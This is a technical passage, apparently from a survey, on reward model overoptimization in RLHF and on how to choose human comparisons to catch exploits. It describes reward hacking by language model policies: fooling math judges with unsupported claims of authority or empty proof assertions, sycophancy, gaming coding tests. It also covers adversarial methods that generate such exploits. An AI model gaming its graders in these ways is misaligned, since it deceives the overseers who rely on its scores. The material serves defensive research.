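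When Afrin and Shihab measured four real reward models, averaging them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones. At the same level of correlation, averaging an unlimited number would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. But they measured error against another reward model, and noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by all four, so the true figures may be higher.

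In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The training labels came from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped. They then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for variance. Neither method led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, but the plain average did. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

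Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds were the most useful. With the largest models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single reward models.

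Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so this preference had no obvious source in the labels. Summaries doubled in length because optimization greatly exaggerated a slight preference for longer ones in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two answers are close in quality but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout and some other methods have the same problem.

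A policy can still exploit an average of unrelated models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the scores that four language models from different developers gave to solutions to math problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average score kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but the proof assumes that the models are independent approximations of the true reward, and models trained on the same labels are not independent.

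A shared error is worse for choosing comparisons than an ordinary gap in knowledge. If all five members of an ensemble score the quirky response at 4, their disagreement is zero, and a rule based on disagreement will never select it for comparison. Searching for new responses that split the ensemble also misses errors that all its members share.

### Unfamiliar responses as a warning

Another approach is to look for responses unlike those the policy used to produce, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps what predicts people's choices and discards the rest. The possible lists form the model's latent space. For a response with list z, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance

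D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. It measures distance in units of the normal variation in each direction. If the original responses follow a Gaussian, D² has a known distribution, and the method flags any response so distant that fewer than 1% of the original ones would be.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original ones. The fraction of responses flagged as outliers can therefore warn of exploitation during training. GPT-4 labeled which responses were exploits, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of those labels. The method could also miss a quirk if the reward model compresses it into the same numbers as real quality.

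Distance measures how unfamiliar a response is, and an unusually good response can be unfamiliar too. Miao and colleagues penalize distant responses during training, which may discourage good responses as well as bad ones. Sending some of them to labelers would show which are good. High-scoring outliers are therefore good candidates for comparison even when an ensemble agrees about them.

### Testing the estimate where the optimizer goes

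An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is accurate for the responses that optimization produces. The basic test is calibration. Among comparisons where the model predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer the first response, they should pick it about 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of comparisons with similar predictions.

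Developers often calculate a reward model's average error on held-out comparisons from the original policy, which can hide large errors on rare responses. In the invented example, the reward model overstates a quirky response's chance of beating a typical one by 71 points. Few random pairs contain the quirk, so this adds only slightly more than 1 point to the average error. If each pair instead includes the highest-scoring of 500 responses, nearly every pair contains the quirk, and the average error exceeds 60 points.

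Real reward models also become less accurate as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries, using a larger model as the judge. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell toward chance level (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point.

To test the reward model on the kind of responses the final policy will produce, the developer first optimizes a policy against the current reward model as hard as the final policy will be optimized. The developer then pairs this policy's highest-scoring responses to a random set of prompts with ordinary responses from the starting policy, and asks people to choose between them. The selection rule under test should not supply the pairs, because adaptive selection can make the resulting estimates look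 better than they are.

The most revealing pairs are those where every member of the ensemble, or nearly every sample from the posterior, gives the high-scoring response at least a 90% chance of being preferred. If people choose it only 60% of the time, the members share an error that does not show up as disagreement between them. With 100 such pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so a gap of 30 points is easy to detect. Detecting a small gap would take many more labels, and a formal guarantee would take more still. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on how much true quality a search could lose, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000.

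A stronger reward model is a doubtful substitute for people in this test. The two outside models that Afrin and Shihab used as yardsticks had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where answers can be checked automatically, the test is easy enough to run throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check all 25,600 responses in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not found answers that the reward systematically overrated. For open-ended tasks, developers have to use some of their human labels for the test and repeat it as the policy changes, because good calibration on earlier responses is weak evidence of good calibration on those the optimizer has found since.

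## Finding the responses the optimizer will move toward

A selection rule can rank only the comparisons in its pool. If no candidate contains the exploit, people will never label it, however good the uncertainty estimate is. The pool is also small compared with the set of responses used in training. A short training run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. A pattern that the policy produces once in 10,000 responses will appear about eight times in that run, and training can reinforce it each time. A pool of 1,000 responses from the same policy has only a 10% chance of containing the pattern.

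### Sampling the current policy

The easiest pool to collect is the policy's current output. Many methods for training simulated robots instead pick comparisons from the whole replay buffer, a store of past behavior that the policy goes on learning from. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate selection rules often do little better than random choice.

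In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the other. It gets eight labels in all, each comparing two clips of five steps. They tried choosing clips at random from the buffer, choosing those on which an ensemble disagreed most, and choosing only recent ones. The first two methods mostly picked clips from places the current policy did not visit. The agent learned much faster with recent clips.

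They support the idea with a bound. Suppose the reward model's average error is at most ε over the situations the current policy visits, and the training algorithm's own estimate of long-run reward is off by at most α. Then

error in the policy's estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 point. Errors on behavior the policy never shows do not enter the formula. But the bound covers only the value of the current policy. The optimizer's next move depends on scores for behavior the policy has not yet adopted, and those scores can be wrong by any amount.

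Hu and colleagues restrict comparisons to a "policy-aligned" buffer, which holds the ten most recent trajectories in most tasks and 30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks. They pick pairs from it at random and use a single reward model. In all 15 combinations of task and label budget, their method had a better average final result than two methods that choose pairs by ensemble disagreement. With 100 labels on a walking task, their method scored 803 and the others 389 and 611, while training on the true reward gave 949. Results varied widely between runs, and the method includes two other changes, extra training on recent behavior and cutting each labeled pair into 20 shorter ones. Recent clips still seem to account for a good part of the gain, because adding them alone to the weaker of the other two methods improved it considerably on three tasks.

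Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the comparisons came from the whole buffer. Because the whole buffer mostly holds the policy's past behavior, the experiment compares present behavior with past behavior and doesn't test whether labels on likely future behavior would help. Very small buffers also have a drawback. Hu and colleagues suspect that clips from only five trajectories are often too similar to be informative.

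A program supplied most of the labels in these experiments, but two people also labeled 100 comparisons for a running task, and the method again beat its rival. The program's labels were based only on forward speed, and agents trained on them sometimes rolled over, while the agent trained on human labels ran more naturally. A program used in place of human judgment can have exploitable flaws of its own, and more labels from the same program will not correct them.

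For a language model, the equivalent step is to generate fresh responses from the current policy instead of reusing pairs from an earlier one. Choosing among these at random is the baseline that any more complex rule has to beat. Its weakness is that labels can come too late. Ibarz and colleagues found that labels corrected a loophole after the policy had begun to use it. This works as long as labeling continues and a few bad responses do no harm. But labeling usually stops before optimization does, and an exploit that first appears after the last batch of labels goes uncorrected.

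### Pushing ahead of the policy

Best-of-n sampling can find some of the responses the optimizer will move toward, using little compute. Suppose again that the policy produces a pattern once in 10,000 responses, and that the reward model scores it above everything else. Among 1,000 pairs of ordinary responses, we should expect 0.2 to contain it. If one response in each pair is instead the highest-scoring of 500, we should expect about 49. The labelers do the same amount of work, but the policy generates about half a million extra responses. This method would still miss a pattern that appears once in a billion responses.

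A developer can look further ahead by training a disposable copy of the policy against the current reward model for longer than planned and seeing what it produces. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this as a baseline in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, training for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model ranked a response above the alternative and a much larger gold reward model ranked it below. The overtrained policy succeeded on only 8% of test prompts. Many of its responses were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

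Their own method, Adv-RM, searches for worse failures. It trains an adversarial policy on two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

adversarial reward = R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that a response that misses the threshold always earns less than one that clears it. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ at 8, 10 and 12. With λ at 10 and T at 0, a response that the target scores at 1.5 and the other model scores at −2 earns 21.5, while one that both score at 1.5 earns −13.5. The researchers then keep only the responses that clear the threshold and on which the two models disagree far more than on ordinary responses.

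The attacks succeeded on every test prompt in the simulated setting. Against three of the strongest public reward models of the time, people confirmed that 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 18% to 24% for the overtrained policy. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Each figure comes from about 50 pairs, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

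It is less clear that an ordinary optimizer would produce such responses. With λ at 10, a response that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −3 gets a reward of 30.5, more than the one scored at 1.5 and −2. Once past the threshold, the adversarial policy gains much more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. It therefore finds terrible responses that the target scores somewhat above average, whereas an ordinary optimizer moves toward whatever the target scores highest. The overtrained policy's excessive formatting is a minor failure, but a more realistic example of what an ordinary optimizer would produce.

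In the experiments, Adv-RM's measure of disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05) and a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Extreme disagreement is therefore a good reason to show someone a response, but small differences in disagreement are not.

### Exploits that every reward model shares

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM cannot find a bad response that both reward models overrate. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use only one reward model, which is frozen. They train a policy called the Hacker to score high on it, with a KL penalty to keep the text plausible. A second network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal representation of each response to estimate the probability that the response is good. The Hacker gets more reward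 when it fools the Auditor, so the two improve together.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from. For each prompt in the preference data, the method takes the response people preferred, the one they rejected and one from the Hacker, and calculates

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's response's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's representation, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that G is 2. If the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, with C at 0.9, then S is 0.2. If it differs in a mostly unrelated way, with C at 0.1, then S is 1.8.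 An exploit that exaggerates what people liked in the preferred response will therefore have a low S, and Beigi and colleagues concede that their method may miss it.

Beigi and colleagues isolated the value of the search by retraining a reward model on the Hacker's responses and comparing it with one trained by Adv-RM. After reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user objects) was 43.1% with the Hacker's data, 47.6% with Adv-RM and 67.6% with ordinary training. In a coding task, the share of answers that gamed the tests was 32.3%, 36.4% and 56.9%, respectively. Two other models showed similar differences. The advantage over Adv-RM is modest but fits their explanation that two reward models trained on the same data share its biases. Using the Auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses during training lowered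 both rates much further, to 36.4% and 18.4%, but that is a defense rather than a way of finding comparisons.

### Who labels the failures

Adv-RM adds adversarial responses to the training data without human labels. It pairs each one with an above-average ordinary response and records the adversarial response as the loser. The four annotators judged pairs only to evaluate the attacks. The Hacker's responses also get no human labels.

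Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also infer the label from the policy that wrote the response. To find bad responses that score too high, their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, whose responses should be bad. At each step, it picks from that policy's most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) the one that raises the reward model's score most, with some weight on fluency. To find good responses that score too low, it starts with a well-trained policy and picks tokens that lower the score. It keeps a result only if the reward model now ranks the pair in the wrong order.

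REFORM searches for responses that the reward model underrates. Current-policy samples and best-of-n picks are unlikely to include them, because a policy trained to score high moves away from them. Underrating a good response does not cause overoptimization, but it causes regret if that response is the best one available.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fit best, which added about 10% to the data. The retrained models were on average less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang mention another round of human labels as a way to make the method more reliable.

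Automatic labels take little effort to produce and are nearly always right for gibberish, but they are less reliable for subtler exploits. Beigi and colleagues examined high-scoring responses and found that 303 of 305 were exploits in the coding task, but only 74 of 106 were in the sycophancy task. Marking every high scorer in the sycophancy task as bad would have been wrong 30% of the time, and the errors would have taught the reward model to penalize good answers.

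Human labels look affordable here. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 adversarial pairs, which is a small labeling job by the standards of reward modeling. Adding more made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar. The attacks stopped working after two rounds of attack and retraining. Policies trained on the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although in the simulated setting their peak performance was only slightly better. Most of the cost was computation, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, so someone who has already paid for the search may as well have people label the responses it finds.

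### Synthesizing behavior to ask about

A robot can't safely try everything an optimizer might find. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people judge behavior that never took place. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment, which predicts what happens after each action, from random exploration. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximizes

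J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and J measures how useful a label would be. The weight λ keeps the result realistic. Suppose one trajectory has a J of 5 and a log-probability of −40, and another has a J of 3 and a log-probability of −10. The search selects the first, less plausible one when λ is 0 and the second when λ is 0.1.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J and synthesize a separate trajectory for each:

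| What J maximizes | What the label is for |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Settling rewards the model is unsure of |
| Predicted reward | Exposing behavior the model overrates |
| Negative predicted reward | Checking what the model considers unsafe |
| Distance from behavior already labeled | Covering ground when uncertainty estimates are poor |

Maximizing predicted reward is the most direct way to look for exploits, because the optimizer will later do the same. It also works when all members of an ensemble share an error. Selecting novel responses can also help with shared errors, but novel responses aren't especially likely to score highly.

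In the main test, an agent trained in one corner of a map, near its goal, and then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that asked only about behavior in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. These methods also learned to rate moving past the goal, toward the trap, as good. The researchers deliberately placed the trap where ordinary exploration would rarely reach it, which favored ReQueST. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, a fairer test because it had no such difference between training and test. There, it also outperformed using random samples from its own model of the environment.

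How realistic the trajectories should be depended on the task. On the map, unrealistic ones were essential. In the racing game, allowing only trajectories that were possible under the learned model gave the best results, partly because strange images are hard for people to judge. The judges were programs, though, which labeled each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons would also work in principle.

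*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in which people did the labeling. The researchers trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a network could learn to predict what the agent would see. One contractor then spent 8 hours watching 500 clips of random behavior generated by the network and drawing a curve of the reward over time for each. After training a reward model on these curves, the researchers synthesized another 200 clips, half with the highest predicted reward they could find and half with the lowest, which a person rated in 2 hours. They could repeat this until a person judged the reward model good enough.

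The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Across versions of the arena, training the agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors'. These results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the benefit of the 200 optimized clips. But they show that people can usefully rate synthesized behavior if the model producing it is good enough.

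A language model needs no separate model of the environment, because its behavior consists only of generating a response. The KL penalty then serves the same purpose as λ log p(τ), so training a policy to score high on the reward model under a KL penalty amounts to ReQueST's second objective.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

Searches like these can find more failures than people have time to label, and a policy will exploit only some of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which one the policy will exploit first. The reward in this paper comes from a language model judge that marks each answer to a math problem right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

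Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate × responses per step

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, which they estimate from 4,000 samples. The false-positive rate is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is then the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step. One of their runs, with 256 responses per step, had two patterns in competition:

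| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming authority ("my advanced algorithms") | 2.13% | 61% | 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 = 3.3 |
| Asserting a proof without giving one | 0.59% | 90% | 0.0059 × 0.90 × 256 = 1.4 |

The policy exploited the claim of authority first, although an audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the empty proof, which the judge accepts nine times out of ten. This exploitation started at step 60. A formula fitted to earlier runs, in which the time to exploitation is roughly inversely proportional to exposure, predicted a start at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

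In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs across seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and propensity alone identified it in 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently, and the exposure ranking was correct every time. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure identified the first exploited pattern in three.

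A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. In a group of eight where a share q of responses earn a reward, each rewarded response gets an advantage of

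√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is 1.87 at q = 0.2, typical of hard problems, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, typical of easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counted more than twice as much on hard problems, and all the exploitation happened there. A pool for labelers should probably be built from prompts on which the policy rarely does well.

These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The researchers looked for 14 known types of exploit, and a larger policy may find others. They also had to plant the patterns, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy showed any of them, too few for exploitation to begin. They mixed the patterns into an earlier round of training, where planted examples made up about a quarter of the data in most runs. In the six runs with two patterns, planted examples made up 3%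 to 3.8% of the data, and the prediction still held.

Exposure also describes only the starting policy. In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. In a repeat of the run in the table, the empty proof had an exposure of only 0.9 at the start. The claim of authority took off at step 50 and the empty proof at step 70, and by the end the empty proof had replaced the claim of authority. Once most of a group's responses contain the first exploit, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can beat the group's average. A developer who corrects the first exploit and leaves the rest has to measure exposure again, because both the policy and the ranking will have changed.

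The idea needs some adaptation for reward models that learn from comparisons, since these give graded scores and open-ended tasks have no answer key. A program can measure propensity by counting how often the policy produces a pattern, and it can also measure the score the pattern earns, but people have to judge whether that score is too high. A sensible approach would be to collect suspicious patterns with an adversarial search, multiply each one's frequency by how often it beats the average score for its prompt, and have people label those with the highest products.

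### How far ahead to look

Samples from the current policy are certain to be relevant but may miss the exploit that matters, while adversarial responses may include failures the policy would never have reached. The KL penalty helps estimate which failures the policy could reach, because the policy that maximizes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

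Take the invented example again, with ordinary scores following a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the quirky response scoring 4. The share of quirky responses in the fully optimized policy depends on how common they were at the start:

| Starting share | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 80% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 4% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

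At 1 in 100, the quirk dominates under all but the strongest penalty, and ordinary sampling would have found it easily. At 1 in a million, it stays rare whatever the penalty, because honest responses that score just as high are more common, so labeling it would be mostly wasted effort. Looking ahead is useful in the middle row, where a modest pool would probably miss the quirk and a weak penalty would make it common.

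The score matters as much as the starting share. If the reward model scored the one-in-a-million response at 8 instead of 4, its share at τ = 0.5 would be 55%. A rare exploit is therefore worth labeling if its score is far above that of any ordinary response, and adversarial searches should be designed to find the highest scores as well as disagreement. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. A short run may never sample a response that rare, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs without planted patterns, where no exploitation occurred in 300 steps. However, they report that in an earlier study, a policy exploited one of the same judges without planted patterns.

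A reasonable pool would consist mainly of pairs in which one response is the best of many from the current policy, on prompts the policy finds hard. A smaller part would come from an adversarial search, limited to patterns that the calculation shows the policy could reach. Policies optimized for different reward functions drawn from the posterior can supply further candidates. There is little experimental evidence on the right proportions. Rahtz and colleagues had people label 500 clips of random behavior and 200 of optimized behavior, but they did not present that ratio as the best one. The developer has to rebuild the pool as the policy changes, because a pattern that appears in one in a million responses at the start may appear in one in a hundred a few rounds later.

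## Scoring a comparison by expected information gain

Once a developer has a pool of candidate comparisons and a set of reward functions sampled from the posterior, they rank the candidates using a formula called the acquisition function. A common choice is expected information gain, the average number of bits by which one answer reduces uncertainty about the reward. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, which values an experiment by how much its outcome is expected to reduce entropy (*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, 2023).

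### Deriving the formula

Let R be the unknown reward function and Y the labeler's answer. H(R) is the entropy of the posterior, which is 1.58 bits if there are three equally probable reward functions. The information gain is this entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(R) − E_Y[H(R | Y)]

Computing it this way is slow, because every possible answer to every candidate leads to a different posterior. With 20,000 candidates, a developer would have to update the posterior 40,000 times to choose one question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by rearranging the formula. The joint entropy of the reward function and the answer is the same whichever of the two we learn first:

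H(R, Y) = H(Y) + E_Y[H(R | Y)] = H(R) + E_R[H(Y | R)]

Therefore

gain = H(Y) − E_R[H(Y | R)]

Now every entropy is that of a single answer with two possible values, and nobody has to update the posterior until a label arrives. Suppose there are M sampled reward functions, and p_m is the chance that people pick A if the m-th one is right. With p̄ for the average of these chances and H(p) for the entropy formula given earlier,

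gain ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. The second term measures label noise, the average entropy that would remain if we knew the reward. Subtracting it penalizes questions that people would answer almost at random. The score is highest when the reward functions make confident predictions that contradict one another. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

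Here is the calculation for three equally probable reward functions and three candidate comparisons:

| Comparison | A's reward minus B's under each function | Average chance of A | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the reward were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disputed winner | 2, 2, −2 | 63% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Disputed margin | 1, 3, 6 | 89% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

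For the disputed winner, the three predicted chances are 88%, 88% and 12%. Each has an entropy of 0.53 bits, and their average, 63%, has an entropy of 0.95 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.43 bits, calculated before rounding. The original formula gives the same result. An answer favoring A would leave 1.28 bits of uncertainty about the reward function, and one favoring B would leave 0.96. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 1.16 bits, which is 0.43 less than the initial 1.58.

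The rule selects one question at a time because planning a whole sequence is computationally intractable. This may lose little information. A guarantee in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) implies that a sequence chosen this way is at least 63% as informative as the best sequence of the same length, and that one three times as long is at least 95% as informative as that best sequence. The guarantee assumes a finite set of possible questions and no sampling error. It also takes the posterior as given, so information gain, like ensemble disagreement, misses errors that all the sampled reward functions share.

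### Simpler rules and what they select

Several older or cheaper rules look similar but rank the same three comparisons differently:

| Comparison | Information gain | Expected volume removed | Standard deviation of the reward difference | Variance of the predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0 | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed winner | **0.43** | 0.47 | 1.89 | **0.129** |
| Disputed margin | 0.11 | 0.19 | **2.05** | 0.014 |

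Volume removal, which was popular in robotics, treats an answer as eliminating part of the posterior. If the labeler picks A, each reward function keeps a share p_m of its probability and loses the rest, so the total loss is 1 − p̄. If the labeler picks B, the total loss is p̄. The expected loss is therefore 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is highest when p̄ is 50%, so a tie reaches the maximum. Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing a trajectory with itself is also optimal under this rule, although the answer would provide no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different one.

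Volume removal tends to produce near-ties. In one example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated environments and found that learning was significantly faster with information gain. Letting simulated users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a good deal, but it remained slower. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, includes both rules, along with others designed to avoid showing people nearly identical options.

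For two responses, volume removal ranks comparisons in the same order as the entropy of the answer, since both depend only on p̄ and peak at 50%. A newer method has the same weakness. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) chooses comparisons for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison has two possible training updates, one for each answer. The method divides the average size of the two updates by the standard deviation, by analogy with the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk.

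In DPO, the size of the update is proportional to 1 − p if the labeler picks A and to p if the labeler picks B, where p is the chance of A that the current policy implies. The other factors are the same for both answers and cancel. If both answers count as equally likely, the score is

1 / |2p − 1|

The score is 1.3 when p is 88%, 10 when p is 55%, and infinite at a tie. A second version weights each answer by its predicted probability but ranks comparisons in the same order. Belakaria and colleagues report win rates up to 5% better than the baseline's, using less than 18% of the available comparisons. Choosing uncertain pairs can evidently help, but this score does not distinguish a true tie from a comparison on which plausible reward functions disagree.

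Ensemble disagreement does make that distinction, but which pair scores highest depends on what the developer measures. The standard deviation of the reward difference is highest for the disputed margin, where all three functions agree that A is better. The variance of the predicted choice is highest for the disputed winner. Asghari and colleagues use the variance of the predicted choice. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the labeler compares the pair whose predicted choice varies most across 100 ensemble members. Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement in their original experiments and called it a crude approximation.

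The variance of the predicted choice is close to information gain in one respect. When the predicted chances don't vary much,

gain ≈ 0.72 × Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

For the disputed winner, this gives 0.40 bits, compared with an exact value of 0.43. The denominator matters for exploits because a reward model usually assigns them a high chance of winning. At the same variance, a comparison with an average predicted chance of 95% gives about five times as many bits as one at 50%, a difference that ranking by variance alone ignores.

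### Optimal design

A developer can also score comparisons using Fisher information, which requires only one fitted reward model. Each comparison contributes a matrix, and criteria from optimal design, a branch of statistics, specify which property of the matrices' sum to optimize. D-optimality maximizes the determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the predictions the developer cares about. A simple greedy version of G-optimality is to label the pair with the most uncertain reward difference.

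D-optimality is closely related to information gain. If the posterior is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, and adding one comparison reduces that entropy by approximately

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) Var(r(A) − r(B)))

The variance comes from the last-layer Laplace approximation. When it is 1, the expected information gain is 0.16 bits for a comparison predicted at 50% and 0.01 bits for one predicted at 98%.

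Like any use of Fisher information, the formula undervalues comparisons on which the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose the posterior gives a 95% chance that the quirky response from the invented example is worth 4 and a 5% chance that it is worth −1, while a typical response is worth 0. The information gain from comparing the two responses, averaged over both possibilities, is 0.14 bits, but the D-optimal formula, with p taken from the more probable reward, gives 0.015. A developer who has posterior samples should use them here. Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such local approximations for deep reward models has not been fully studied. The problem is old. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports that classical work showed that the best set of comparisons for a Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly on the rewards one is trying to learn.

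Even so, D-optimality did well in the broadest of these comparisons. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied it to the last layer of a neural reward model, treating that layer's inputs as fixed features and retraining the whole network after each batch of labels. They tested eight selection methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on one helpfulness dataset and one harmlessness dataset. Other reward models supplied the labels. In each round, the methods chose from 20,000 candidate pairs, built from 500 prompts with ten responses each.

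Shen and colleagues measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good the response it ranked highest was. The second test is more relevant to overoptimization, since picking the best of 500 exposes rare overrated responses. D-optimality performed best and varied least between runs, whether or not it took earlier labels into account. It beat a batch version of BALD, among other methods. Shen and colleagues suggest that the full Bayesian method was less robust because it also has to handle uncertainty about the earlier layers. The result therefore seems to count against one approximation of information gain rather than information gain itself, which D-optimality also approximates.

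The last layer can distinguish responses only by their features. If real and made-up citations produce the same features, no design based on those features can take that difference into account when selecting comparisons. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative embeddings, the lists of numbers that the language model supplies as input.

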